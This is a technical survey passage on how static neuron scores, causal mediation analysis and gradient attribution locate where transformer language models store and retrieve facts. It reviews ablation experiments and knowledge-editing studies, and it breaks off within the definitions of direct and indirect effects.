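# Static neuron attribution, causal mediation analysis and gradient-based attribution: what each can establish about where language models store and retrieve information

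## What it means to locate a fact inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a capable model assigns "Paris" a high probability. It computes this probability using its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. Researchers want to know which weights, or which intermediate results computed from them, are responsible for the answer, partly so that someone could correct a wrong fact without retraining the whole network.

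Methods for locating a fact inside a language model fall into three families: static scores, causal mediation analysis and gradient-based attribution. Each family produces a ranking of the model's parts. Saying that the fact is "located" or "stored" in the top-ranked parts can mean several different things, which are easier to separate after following a prompt through the network.

### One prompt through a transformer

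Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the architecture in the form that most interpretability work now uses. The prompt has five tokens. For each one the model looks up a vector, its embedding. From then on every position in the prompt has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to that vector twice, once from its attention block and once from its feed-forward block:

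$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Each transformer block adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so a later block can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. According to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for finding and editing facts in transformers, researchers in the field have converged on this view.

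Attention moves information between positions. The model takes its prediction from the last position, which here holds "is", a token whose embedding contains no information about France. Each attention block has several heads, and each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the current position's stream. If a head at the last position puts most of its weight on "France", it adds a transformed version of the vector at "France" to the last position's stream.

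The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Leaving out bias terms, its output is a sum over neurons:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_u n_u\, v_u, \qquad n_u = g(k_u \cdot x)$$

Here $k_u$ is the neuron's key, a vector of input weights; $g$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero; $n_u$ is the activation, a single number; and $v_u$ is the value, the vector that the activation scales. The key and the value are fixed weights, so the prompt affects only $n_u$. Llama-7B, a model from Meta, has 11,008 such neurons in each of its 32 layers, so locating a fact among them means searching about 352,000 neurons.

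Many newer models use a gated version, SwiGLU, in which the activation is $n_u = (w_u \cdot x)\,\text{Swish}(k_u \cdot x)$, where $w_u$ is a second input vector and Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The sum over neurons has the same form, but the activation can be large and negative, in which case the neuron subtracts a multiple of its value vector from the stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per token, to get a logit for each token. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, the logit of "Paris" is also a sum, with a separate term for every head and every neuron. However, the model rescales the stream before each block and again before the unembedding,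 and the scale depends on the whole vector, so the split into terms is exact only if the analyst treats that scale as a constant.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) traces this process in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The paper fills 15 templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is", with 15 countries, and after each layer it applies the unembedding to the last position's stream as if the network ended there. In the resulting predictions, the country's name became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. Two heads, one in each of those layers, attend mainly to the country token and carry it to the last position. The layer-9 head also does part of the lookup, since its weight matrix returns some capital cities among the top tokens even when it receives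 only a country's bare embedding.

The feed-forward block of layer 10 completes the switch from the country to the capital, which moves ahead only once the model has added the block's output to the residual stream. Decoded alone, that output gives essentially zero probability to both words, since it lies almost at right angles to their unembedding vectors (cosine similarities of 0.048 and 0.034). It shifts the stream slightly from "France" towards "Paris", which is too little to show when the output is decoded alone over the whole vocabulary but enough to change the order when the two words are already close. Lv and colleagues therefore warn against decoding a component's output in isolation. They also found that GPT-2 small gives the correct capital a final probability of only 5.53% on these bare prompts, as it tends to favour safe continuations such as "not".

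So even in this short trace, two components could be what maps France to Paris, an attention head in layer 9 or a feed-forward block in layer 10.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Most of the search for facts has nonetheless concentrated on feed-forward neurons, because of an influential reading of the formula above in which each key detects a pattern in the incoming vector and each value is what the memory returns when that pattern is present. The idea is as old as the architecture; *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces it to the original Transformer authors. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) turned it into an empirical claim in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They noted that a feed-forward layer differs from an earlier design called a neural memory only in its nonlinearity (the neural memory applies a softmax over its keys),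 and then asked what the memories contain.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a model with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons, trained on text from Wikipedia. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, graduate students in language processing read the 25 training prefixes that produced the highest activation and looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word. In layers 10 to 16 they were more often semantic. For example, one key in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

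The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the output embedding and compared the resulting top token with the token that followed the input that most strongly activated the corresponding key. Agreement was near zero up to layer 10 and rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. Chance agreement would be 0.0004%, so the effect is real, but the tokens didn't match for the great majority of neurons. A layer's output also usually isn't determined by a single neuron. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its neurons.

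The output is a weighted sum of value vectors as a matter of algebra, so this is true of every such layer, including one with random weights. But it is a hypothesis about one neuron that its key detects "France, asked about its capital" and its value promotes "Paris", and Geva and colleagues did not test for facts of that kind.

Single neurons are still a reasonable unit of analysis because the nonlinearity acts on each activation separately. Ferrando and colleagues explain that this makes a neuron's axis special in a way that a coordinate of the residual stream is not. In a purely linear network, one could rotate the hidden vector, undo the rotation in the next matrix, and get the same output. The main alternative is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a larger set of directions, few of them active at once. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories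 Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) scored both on the same benchmark and found similar results. In the middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, classifiers detecting properties such as sentiment reached an accuracy of 0.846 from autoencoder features and 0.827 from plain neurons. However, they also reached 0.798 from a transformer with random weights, so the test is better evidence that the two units are comparable than that either is meaningful.

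Attention heads also store information. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of head that act at the last position. Some attend to the subject and extract its attributes, whether or not the prompt asks for them, some attend to the relation and extract many answers of the right type, and some do both. On that account, the model answers "Paris" because the heads' contributions add up in its favor. Because attention stores information too, *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) extends the word "neuron" to attention, pairing each column of a head's output matrix (as value) with a row of its value matrix (as key).

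### Four claims in one word

Suppose a method picks out one neuron for the prompt "The capital of France is". Saying that the fact is located in that neuron could mean any of the following.

1. Writing: the neuron's output, activation times value, raises the score of "Paris".
2. Dependence: if one replaced the neuron's activation with some other number and ran the rest of the model, the probability of "Paris" would fall.
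3. Sensitivity: a very small change in the activation would change the probability of "Paris" at a high rate.
4. Storage: the neuron's weights hold the pairing of France with Paris, ready for any prompt that calls for it.

The neurons that directly promote an answer are not always the ones the model depends on to produce it. A neuron in an early layer may add nothing that resembles "Paris" and still matter, because its output activates a later neuron that does. Yu and Ananiadou call the early one a query neuron and the later one a value neuron. When they set 1,000 query neurons in Llama-7B to zero for each prompt, the probability of the correct token fell by 95% on average, against about 1% for 1,000 random neurons, although they could read little of interest from most query neurons' value vectors. A neuron may also promote "Paris" alongside dozens of others that do the same, in which case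 removing it has almost no effect.

Sensitivity and dependence also differ for a simpler reason, the shape of the softmax. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers and one neuron supplies the whole of an 8-point logit lead for "Paris", the probability $p$ of "Paris" is 0.9997 with the neuron and 0.5 without it. But the derivative of the probability with respect to the lead is $p(1-p)$, about 0.0003, so a ranking by derivatives would put this neuron near the bottom. When a neuron's activation is already zero, setting it to zero changes nothing, yet the derivative with respect to its activation may be large.

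Writing, dependence and sensitivity describe retrieval, because all three concern activations, which exist only during one run. Storage concerns the weights, which are the same on every prompt. The difference is clear when the prompt contains the answer. If the text says "Paris is the capital of France" and then asks for the capital, a head that copies "Paris" from the earlier sentence writes the answer. The output may well depend on that head, but its weights need not store anything about France. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) uses prompts whose context gives a different capital from the memorized one, and tests which of the two each attention head promotes.

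Even without copying, showing that a neuron helps retrieve a fact falls well short of showing that it stores the fact. Yu and Ananiadou found 18 value neurons in Llama-7B that ranked in the top 300 on more than half of their prompts about capitals. Those prompts have many different answers, so a neuron that contributes to most of them is very unlikely to store any single one. One value neuron they show from GPT-2 large promotes Chile, Nicaragua, Finland, Ireland and Belarus, among others. It looks like a neuron for country names in general, and which country the model produces must depend on what else is added to its output.

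In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) doubt that "storing a fact" is the right description and hold that feed-forward weights contain "token expression patterns" instead. They reason that if the weights held the knowledge that Ottawa is Canada's capital, an edit that changes the capital to Rome should also lead the model to complete the reverse statement, that Rome is the capital of Canada. The editing method they tested failed at this. The objection counts against the fourth claim if stored knowledge is taken to include such consequences, but not if the claim means only that certain weights turn "France" into "Paris" when the question takes this form.

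### The three families of method

Static scores need one ordinary run of the model. The researcher records the activations and combines them with the weights to compute how much each neuron's output pushes the model towards the answer. The log-probability increase, for example, compares the answer's log-probability with and without that output in the residual stream. Static scores take little enough computation to cover every neuron. They mainly measure what each neuron writes to the stream, so they tend to miss query neurons, whose effect passes through other neurons.

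Causal mediation analysis tests whether a model's output depends on a component by changing that component's activation. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is", replaces one activation with its value from a run on "The capital of Italy is", lets the computation continue, and measures how the prediction of "Paris" changes. The replacement can also be zero, an average over many prompts, or a value from a run on a noisy input. The choice matters because zeros and noise can push the network into states it never reaches on real text. Each component needs its own run, so researchers have mostly applied the method to whole attention heads, layers or residual stream vectors, and less often to individual neurons, which can number in the hundreds of thousands.

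Gradient-based attribution starts by measuring sensitivity. A single backward pass, the same operation used in training, gives the derivative of the answer's score with respect to every activation. A derivative describes only the effect of tiny changes, so researchers usually use it to estimate the effect of a large one, which comes closer to measuring how much the answer depends on the activation. Integrated gradients, the technique used to identify so-called knowledge neurons, averages derivatives along a path from a baseline to the actual activation. Attribution patching multiplies the derivative by the change in activation that a proposed replacement would make.

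None of the three families of methods measures storage directly. Researchers argue for it indirectly, most often by editing the weights that a ranking has picked out and checking which of the model's answers change. A ranking from one family also can't be assumed to substitute for a ranking from another. Yu and Ananiadou tested their static score against seven other static scores, but they list the lack of comparison with causal mediation and gradient methods as a limitation of their work.

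## Static scores: ranking neurons from one forward pass

Direct logit attribution is the simplest way to score a neuron. For the prompt "The capital of France is", it multiplies the neuron's output by the unembedding matrix and takes the entry for "Paris". This entry is the term that the neuron adds directly to the logit of "Paris", with the scale of the final normalization held constant. The method needs only the weights and one recorded activation, and it works the same way for an attention head or a whole layer.

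One token's logit is not enough to score a neuron, however. Yu and Ananiadou give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens. Before the neuron adds its output, the stream gives the tokens logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, or probabilities of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. Suppose the first token is the correct answer.

| Logits the neuron adds | New logits | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 3, 4, 5 | 0.20, 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 |
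| 6, 4, 4, 4 | 7, 6, 7, 8 | 0.20, 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 |
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 7, 4, 5, 6 | 0.64, 0.03, 0.09, 0.23 |
| −6, −2, −2, −2 | −5, 0, 1, 2 | 0.00, 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |

The first two neurons have the same effect, although direct logit attribution gives the second one twice the score. The second neuron adds an extra 3 to every token's logit, which doesn't change the softmax output. The third row is the first neuron with its activation doubled, and the fourth row also reverses the activation's sign, so the size and sign of the activation matter too.

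### The log-probability increase

Yu and Ananiadou's score therefore compares the answer's log-probability with and without the neuron's output. In the notation used so far, where $n_u$ is the activation and $v_u$ the value vector, the score for answer $w$ is

$$\text{Imp}(u) = \log p(w \mid x + n_u v_u) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the last position's residual stream just before the feed-forward block adds its output, and $p(w \mid x)$ is the probability one gets by unembedding $x$ directly, as if the network ended there. For a neuron in an attention block, $x$ is the stream before that block. If $b_t$ is the logit that the neuron's output gives to token $t$, writing out the softmax turns the score into

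$$\text{Imp}(u) = b_w - \log \sum_t p(t \mid x)\, e^{b_t}$$

The first term is the direct logit attribution. The second is a kind of average of what the neuron adds to all tokens' logits, weighted by how probable each token already is. Any amount the neuron adds equally to every token's logit appears in both terms and cancels.

The score is not proportional to the activation. In the four-token example, the neuron that adds 3, 1, 1, 1 scores 1.81 for the first token, and doubling its activation raises the score only to 3.00. The score also depends heavily on the stream. If the first token already had a probability of 0.99, the same neuron would score less than 0.01, because the probability could hardly rise any further. A neuron can also score well without raising the answer's logit. One that adds 0, 0, 0, −3 to the original logits scores 0.95 for the third token because it lowers the logit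 of the fourth, which had ranked first.

Decoding a neuron's output by itself and taking the answer's log-probability gives, apart from a constant, the same score as the formula gives for an empty stream, in which all tokens are equally likely. The score therefore ignores which rival tokens are close to the answer in the actual prompt. This problem occurs with the layer-10 feed-forward block that Lv and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small.

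Yu and Ananiadou justify the score by considering what one neuron adds to the final residual stream, but their formula uses the stream at the neuron's own layer. For a neuron in layer 17 of Llama-7B, the score is how much the neuron changes the prediction of a network cut off at layer 17. Measuring the neuron's direct effect on the actual output would instead require including everything the later layers add to the stream.

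The choice does have the advantage that the scores of whole layers add up exactly to the total rise in log-probability from the embedding to the last layer. This is because each layer starts from the log-probability where the previous one finished. Neurons within a layer all start from the same $x$, so their scores add up only roughly.

### Eight scores compared by ablation

To test whether the score picks out neurons that matter, Yu and Ananiadou took question-and-answer pairs from TriviaQA whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colors, numbers or months. They kept a prompt only if the correct token was among the model's top ten predictions and ranked above every other word of its kind. This left 1,350 prompts for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B, all about facts the model more or less knew.

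For each prompt, they ranked the feed-forward neurons by each of eight static scores, set the parameters of the top ten to zero, and ran the model again. The table gives the correct token's average probability and mean reciprocal rank afterwards (one divided by the token's position in the model's ranking, averaged over prompts). Lower numbers mean that the neurons the score picked were more important.

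| Score used to pick ten neurons | GPT2-large: probability | GPT2-large: reciprocal rank | Llama-7B: probability | Llama-7B: reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 7.1% | 0.361 | 21.5% | 0.551 |
| Log-probability increase | 3.4% | 0.201 | 9.2% | 0.312 |
| Log-probability of the output alone | 3.6% | 0.214 | 10.8% | 0.339 |
| Probability increase | 3.7% | 0.219 | 10.0% | 0.345 |
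| Activation size ÷ vocabulary rank | 4.0% | 0.232 | 13.0% | 0.389 |
| 1 ÷ vocabulary rank | 5.8% | 0.306 | 18.1% | 0.493 |
| Norm of the value vector | 7.1% | 0.363 | 21.3% | 0.549 |
| Activation size × norm | 8.1% | 0.394 | 22.6% | 0.523 |
| Activation size | 8.6% | 0.439 | 22.9% | 0.529 |

"Vocabulary rank" is the answer's position when one decodes the neuron's value vector into a ranking of all tokens.

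The log-probability increase ranked first on every measure. But its lead over the next two scores is small, especially in GPT2-large, and the comparison consists of averages without error bars, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The scores based on size are so far behind these three that their lower ranking is not in doubt.

Activation size fails as a ranking score because the activation only scales a neuron's value vector, which determines the direction of the neuron's contribution. Many of the most active neurons promote tokens that compete with the answer, and when Yu and Ananiadou removed them, the answer's average probability rose in both models. In Llama-7B the average log-probability fell slightly, from −2.24 to −2.35, so the removal helped on some prompts and hurt on others. The norm of the value vector is even less useful because it depends only on the weights, so ranking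 by it selects the same ten neurons for every prompt.

Vocabulary rank contains information about the answer, but using it alone also selects inactive neurons. Dividing the activation size by the rank corrects this and performs almost as well as the best scores in GPT2-large. It performs less well in Llama-7B, perhaps because activations there can be strongly negative, and a score that uses only their size counts neurons that suppress "Paris" as supporting it.

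The choice between probability and log-probability affects which layers appear important. In Llama-7B, ranking neurons by probability increase selected them only from layers 23 to 31, while ranking by log-probability increase selected them from layers 17 to 31. A neuron that raises the answer's probability from 0.01% to 0.1% adds 2.3 to the log-probability but only 0.09 percentage points to the probability, whereas one that raises it from 30% to 60% adds 0.7 and 30 percentage points. Yu and Ananiadou moved from the first layer's input to the final vector in 60 equal steps and decoded the vector at each step. The log-probability rose almost linearly over the first 40 steps and more slowly afterwards, while most of the rise in probability came in the last 20. They accept that their log-probability score may therefore undervalue the deepest layers.

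The test is an intervention, because all later layers respond when the model runs again. It therefore gives evidence that the model depends on the neurons at the top of a static ranking. It doesn't show whether the ranking missed other important neurons.

### Where the six kinds of answer score highest

Yu and Ananiadou also added up the scores of whole layers for each kind of answer:

| | Languages | Capitals | Countries | Colors | Numbers | Months |
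|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large, attention | 7.46 | 6.61 | 6.62 | 4.10 | 2.75 | 4.82 |
| GPT2-large, feed-forward | 0.63 | 1.89 | 1.67 | 3.51 | 4.70 | 2.81 |
| Llama-7B, attention | 6.28 | 5.03 | 6.42 | 3.81 | 2.22 | 5.10 |
| Llama-7B, feed-forward | 1.74 | 4.30 | 2.90 | 4.02 | 5.60 | 3.05 |

In both models, attention contributes more than the feed-forward layers when the answer is a language, capital, country or month, and less when it is a number. In GPT2-large, attention accounts for more than nine-tenths of the rise in log-probability for languages, which is surprising if one expects to find facts in feed-forward neurons.

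Related kinds of answer share layers and heads. Attention layer 23 ranks first in Llama-7B for languages, capitals and countries alike, and so does attention layer 26 in GPT2-large. When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the top 1% of heads for one kind of answer (7 heads in GPT2-large, 10 in Llama-7B), the probability of answers of that kind fell by an average of 53.3% in GPT2-large and 48.2% in Llama-7B. The probability of related kinds of answer fell about as much. For example, removing the heads for capitals cut the probability of country answers by more than half in both models. The probability of unrelated kinds of answer fell by only 9.5% in GPT2-large and 8.7% in Llama-7B. This is one of their better controls, since it rules out that removing these heads simply damages all of the model's predictions.

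They conclude that both kinds of layer store knowledge and that all the important layers are deep. "Store" is too strong, since the score measures only what components write on a given prompt. The result about depth is also partly a product of the method, because the score can only detect output that the unembedding can already decode, and early layers write little of it.

### Thousands of small scores that nearly cancel

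The scores of individual neurons are harder to interpret than those of layers. For the feed-forward neurons of Llama-7B, Yu and Ananiadou report these sums:

| | Languages | Capitals | Countries | Colors | Numbers | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 2.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| Neurons with positive scores | 77.4 | 77.6 | 69.8 | 90.6 | 71.6 | 69.1 |
| Top 100 neurons | 6.4 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
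| Top 200 neurons | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

For languages, the positive scores sum to 77.4 and the total is 2.5, so the negative scores must sum to about −74.9. In GPT2-large, the positive scores for languages sum to 70.1 and the total is 0.0. Positive and negative scores cancel less among attention neurons, where the positive scores for languages in Llama-7B sum to 30.5 and the total is 6.7.

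Yu and Ananiadou point out that the scores of the top 100 feed-forward neurons have a sum similar to that of all neurons together. This doesn't show that those 100 neurons account for the feed-forward layers' contribution, because they make up only 8% of the positive total for languages. The similarity depends on how many top neurons are counted, and positive and negative scores cancel so much that the top neurons' contribution can't sensibly be expressed as a share of the overall sum.

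The same figures help explain why zeroing just 300 value neurons nearly eliminated the answer's probability. For each prompt, Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the top 200 from attention and the top 100 from the feed-forward layers. The probability fell by 99.2% in GPT2-large and 99.6% in Llama-7B, compared with 0.14% for 300 random neurons. (A sentence in their appendix gives slightly smaller falls, but the table beside it agrees with the main text.) When the total is a small difference between two large sums, a modest change to one of them can reverse its sign. For languages, taking 6.4 away from the positive sum would turn a total of +2.5 into −3.9.

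On this reading, the top neurons are unusual because so few of them account for so much of the positive score, which makes them convenient targets for an edit. The answer may still depend on other neurons, since removing many thousands of weaker ones with the same combined score might do just as much damage. Random neurons are also a weak control, because most neurons have scores near zero and removing 300 of them would do little under any theory. A comparison with 300 highly active neurons would have been more informative.

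### Scoring the neurons that activate other neurons

A value neuron writes the answer only if something in the residual stream activates it. Yu and Ananiadou look for that something with a second static score. A value neuron $j$ computes its activation from the product $k_j \cdot x$, where $k_j$ is its key, and $x$ is a sum of the outputs of earlier components. The product therefore splits into one term for each of them, and the term for an earlier neuron $u$ is its query score:

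$$q(u \to j) = k_j \cdot (n_u v_u)$$

For the feed-forward value neurons, the highest-scoring layers are mainly attention layers in the middle and later parts of the network. Several of these also score highly as value layers, so they both promote the answer and activate the neurons that promote it further. Attention reads from every position in the prompt, so to find what activates the attention value neurons, Yu and Ananiadou computed the inner products at every position and took their weighted sum. The highest-scoring layers were then mostly feed-forward layers in the early and middle parts of the network. In GPT2-large, the very first layers ranked highest for all six kinds of answer.

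On their project page, Yu and Ananiadou give a worked example with the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of", which should continue with "basketball". A feed-forward neuron in layer 5 becomes active at the token "can", the end of "Duncan". Together with other neurons, it activates an attention neuron in layer 15 whose value vector decodes to "basketball" and "NBA". Attention neurons of this kind carry the information to the last position and activate feed-forward neurons there, including one in layer 22. The layer-22 neuron's top tokens include "jazz", "rock" and "hockey" as well as "basketball", so it evidently relates to both music and sport. This account assumes that even earlier attention layers have combined "Tim", "Dun" and "can" into one person, which Yu and Ananiadou say they did not verify.

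Ablating 1,000 query neurons per prompt nearly eliminated the correct answer in both Llama-7B and GPT2-large, where its probability fell by 95%. The smallest fall for any kind of answer was 88%, for months in GPT2-large. But there is no test of what else the models lose without these neurons. Early neurons may support many predictions, and a model missing 1,000 of them might produce nonsense whatever the question.

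Yu and Ananiadou found 18 value neurons that recur across most of Llama-7B's prompts about capitals, but only one such query neuron. For languages they found 13 value neurons and one query neuron, and for countries 21 and one. This suggests that query neurons are specific to their prompts. If the value neurons represent capitals in general, the neurons that distinguish France from Italy are more likely to be among the query neurons. The query neurons are therefore probably the better place to start looking for a single fact, even though the value neurons are easier to interpret.

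### Effects that static scores miss or misjudge

Later layers can undo what a neuron writes. Imagine a neuron in layer 5 that adds 4 to the logit of "Paris", and an attention head in layer 20 that reads this output and writes its exact opposite. Direct logit attribution gives the neuron +4 and the head −4, and the log-probability increase also ranks the neuron highly. But setting the neuron to zero leaves the final prediction unchanged, because the head then has nothing to cancel. Later layers could also transform the neuron's output into support for another word, and neither score would reflect this.

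Zeroing ten of the highest-ranked neurons cut the answer's probability by more than half, which would not have happened if later layers usually erased their output. However, those neurons are in the second half of the network, so fewer layers can interfere with them. Later layers are more likely to erase the output of a high-scoring neuron in an early layer.

Value scores also decode the residual stream only at the last position, so a neuron active at "France" cannot receive one, no matter how much the answer depends on it. The query score is meant to cover such neurons.

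Some neurons act through the final normalization. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes entropy neurons, whose value vectors point largely in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero. Such a neuron adds almost nothing to any logit directly, but it increases the norm of the residual stream. The normalization then divides the stream by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits together. Halving the logits in the four-token example, from 1, 2, 3, 4 to 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, lowers the top token's probability from 0.64 to about 0.46 and leaves the order unchanged.

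To test this account, the paper measures what fraction of each neuron's norm lies in those directions and what share of its effect on the output passes through the final normalization. In GPT-2 small, the neurons that score highest on the first measure also score highest on the second. The last layer of LLaMA2 7B contains a distinct group of such neurons.

Direct logit attribution gives an entropy neuron a score near zero. The log-probability increase also gives it a score of zero under Yu and Ananiadou's equations, which multiply the stream by the unembedding without normalizing it first. A version that normalizes both vectors before decoding them would detect the neuron. Leaving out normalization may not matter much to someone searching for facts, since a neuron that makes the model less sure of everything is unlikely to store a fact about France. But it matters to anyone who wants to explain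 the probability of "Paris", because the neuron affects that probability.

The query score also has weaknesses. It ignores the nonlinearity between $k_j \cdot x$ and the activation, on the grounds that this usually leaves the order of neurons unchanged. That is reasonable for one value neuron with a simple activation function, where a larger input gives a larger activation, but less so when $k_j \cdot x$ is far below zero. If $k_j \cdot x$ is −5 and the function is ReLU, an earlier neuron that contributes +2 gets a high query score but has no effect, because the activation is zero with or without it. In gated models such as Llama-7B, an inner product with one of a neuron's two input vectors covers only half of the calculation.

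Attention value neurons have no such nonlinearity, so the score is more reliable in the experiment with 1,000 query neurons. But the query score treats the attention pattern as fixed, so it doesn't capture a neuron's effect on whether a head attends to "France" or to some other token. (Despite the name, query neurons have no special connection with the query vectors that heads use to compute their attention weights.) The score also covers only the direct path from one neuron to another. If an early neuron acts through several intermediate layers, its inner product with the final value neuron's key may be close to zero.

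### From single prompts to concepts

The log-probability increase ranks neurons for one prompt and one answer. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) adapted it in *NEAT* to find neurons for a whole concept, such as hate speech. They ran 2,000 hateful Wikipedia comments through GPT2-large and averaged the last layer's vectors over all tokens and comments. They then fed this "concept vector" back into the model as if it were an input embedding. For each neuron, they removed its output, passed the result straight to the final normalization and unembedding, and summed the absolute changes in log-probability over a list of words typical of the concept.

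This saves a separate search for each example, but it departs from the original score in ways that could matter. In normal use, the first layer never receives an average of last-layer vectors. Because the score uses absolute changes, a neuron that suppresses hateful words ranks as highly as one that promotes them.

The effect on hate speech is very large, but the results are hard to trust. Kavuri and colleagues switched off the top ten neurons and measured how well the model predicted the last token of ten hateful sentences. The correct token's average probability was 0.000005, compared with 0.100 when they selected neurons by the sentence-by-sentence log-probability increase. Its mean reciprocal rank of 0.000065 corresponds to a rank of around 15,000 in a vocabulary of about 50,000, which is worse than one would expect from a model that had only lost a concept. The figures were also nearly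 the same for all ten sentences. General damage to the model would produce this pattern. Kavuri and colleagues did not test harmless sentences, which could have ruled this out, or report a figure for the intact model.

Their gender experiment is more convincing because removing neurons impaired the model's predictions for one gender while leaving those for the other largely intact. The model had to predict from a short biography whether masculine or feminine words should follow, and before any neurons were removed it was right for 98.4% of men and 95.1% of women. Removing one "male" neuron reduced accuracy for men to 69.2%. Removing eleven reduced it to 5.0%, while accuracy for women rose to 99.2%. Removing eleven "female" neurons reduced accuracy for women to 2.9% and left accuracy for men at 96.5%.

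Kavuri and colleagues then tested 561 pairs of sentences about Indian stereotypes. The intact model preferred the stereotypical version 61.3% of the time. This fell to 50.3% without eleven male neurons and to 50.1% without eleven female neurons. They interpret this as removing a bias, but a model that could no longer tell the sentences apart would also score about 50%.

### From single facts to chains of facts

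Multi-hop questions require a model to combine facts. To name the country where Mark Trumbo's sport originated, for example, it has to recall the sport and then the country. Methods that edit a fact in a model's weights often fail on such questions, because the model gives the new answer when asked directly but still uses the old one when the fact is an intermediate step. In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) used the value and query scores to decide which feed-forward layers to edit. They summed the scores by layer, selected the top query layers and the top value layers, and edited both with an existing method called PMET.

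The first test of whether query neurons activate value neurons also provides the most direct evidence that they do. In GPT-J, zeroing the top 100 query neurons in layer 16 reduced performance on two-step questions by 46.2%, and doing the same in layer 18 reduced it by 61.9%. The number of active value neurons fell from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18, and from 33 to 7 in layer 19, while the rest of the network lost only 12. An inner product computed from a single forward pass had predicted which neurons would become inactive.

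ACE does well on average, but its editing results are uneven. On questions from MQuAKE-3K, a benchmark for multi-hop editing, its accuracy averaged 46.5% in GPT-J and 58.2% in the newer Qwen3-8B. Yang and colleagues present these as gains of 9.44 and 37.46 percentage points over PMET, but PMET was not the best competitor. Compared with the highest average among the other methods in each model, the gains are 7.9 and 29.5 points. When only one fact in the chain had changed, ACE scored 45.3% in GPT-J, while the older method MEMIT scored 64.3%.

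Leaving the selected layers out of the edit lowered its accuracy. Without the top three query layers, the average in GPT-J fell from 46.5% to 38.8%, and without the top two value layers, the average in Qwen3-8B fell from 58.2% to 34.7%. These results suggest that the selected layers are useful places to edit. Showing that the scores are a good way to select layers would also require editing the same number of layers chosen another way. The reported layer numbers also call for some caution, because Yang and colleagues place GPT-J's value layers at 28 to 30, but the model's 28 layers are numbered 0 to 27.

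Yang and colleagues also tested removing neurons on the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of". When they removed 27 neurons whose value vectors decoded to words including the correct one, the model answered correctly in only 3.2% of 1,000 samples. When they instead removed 27 neurons with high importance scores but no readable connection to the answer, accuracy was 59.4%. Some neurons may have a high log-probability increase because they suppress a competing token, as in the four-token example, and the model seems able to answer without many of them. Checking whether a neuron's value vector favors the answer takes no further runs of the model, and on this single prompt it separated the neurons the answer depended on from those that only scored well.

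## Causal mediation analysis: measuring effects by replacing activations

Causal mediation analysis measures effects by intervening on the model, whereas a static score only predicts which neurons matter, and researchers then have to test that prediction by ablation. Statisticians developed the method to measure how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Interpretability researchers treat the prompt as the cause, the model's prediction as the outcome, and a neuron, attention head or layer as the mediator.

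### Total, direct and indirect effects

The usual definitions come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2001. In one of its examples, a drug gives some patients a headache, and they treat it with aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore acts partly through aspirin and partly without it, and its manufacturer might want to know how well it would work if it no longer caused headaches.

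Let $x^*$ stand for no drug and $x$ for the drug, let $Z$ be the patient's aspirin intake and let $Y$ be the outcome. $Y_x$ is the outcome when an experimenter sets the treatment to $x$, and $Z_x$ is the amount of aspirin the patient then takes. Averaged over patients, the total effect, natural direct effect and natural indirect effect are

$$\text{TE} = E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

$$\text{NDE} = E[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

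$$\text{NIE} = E[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

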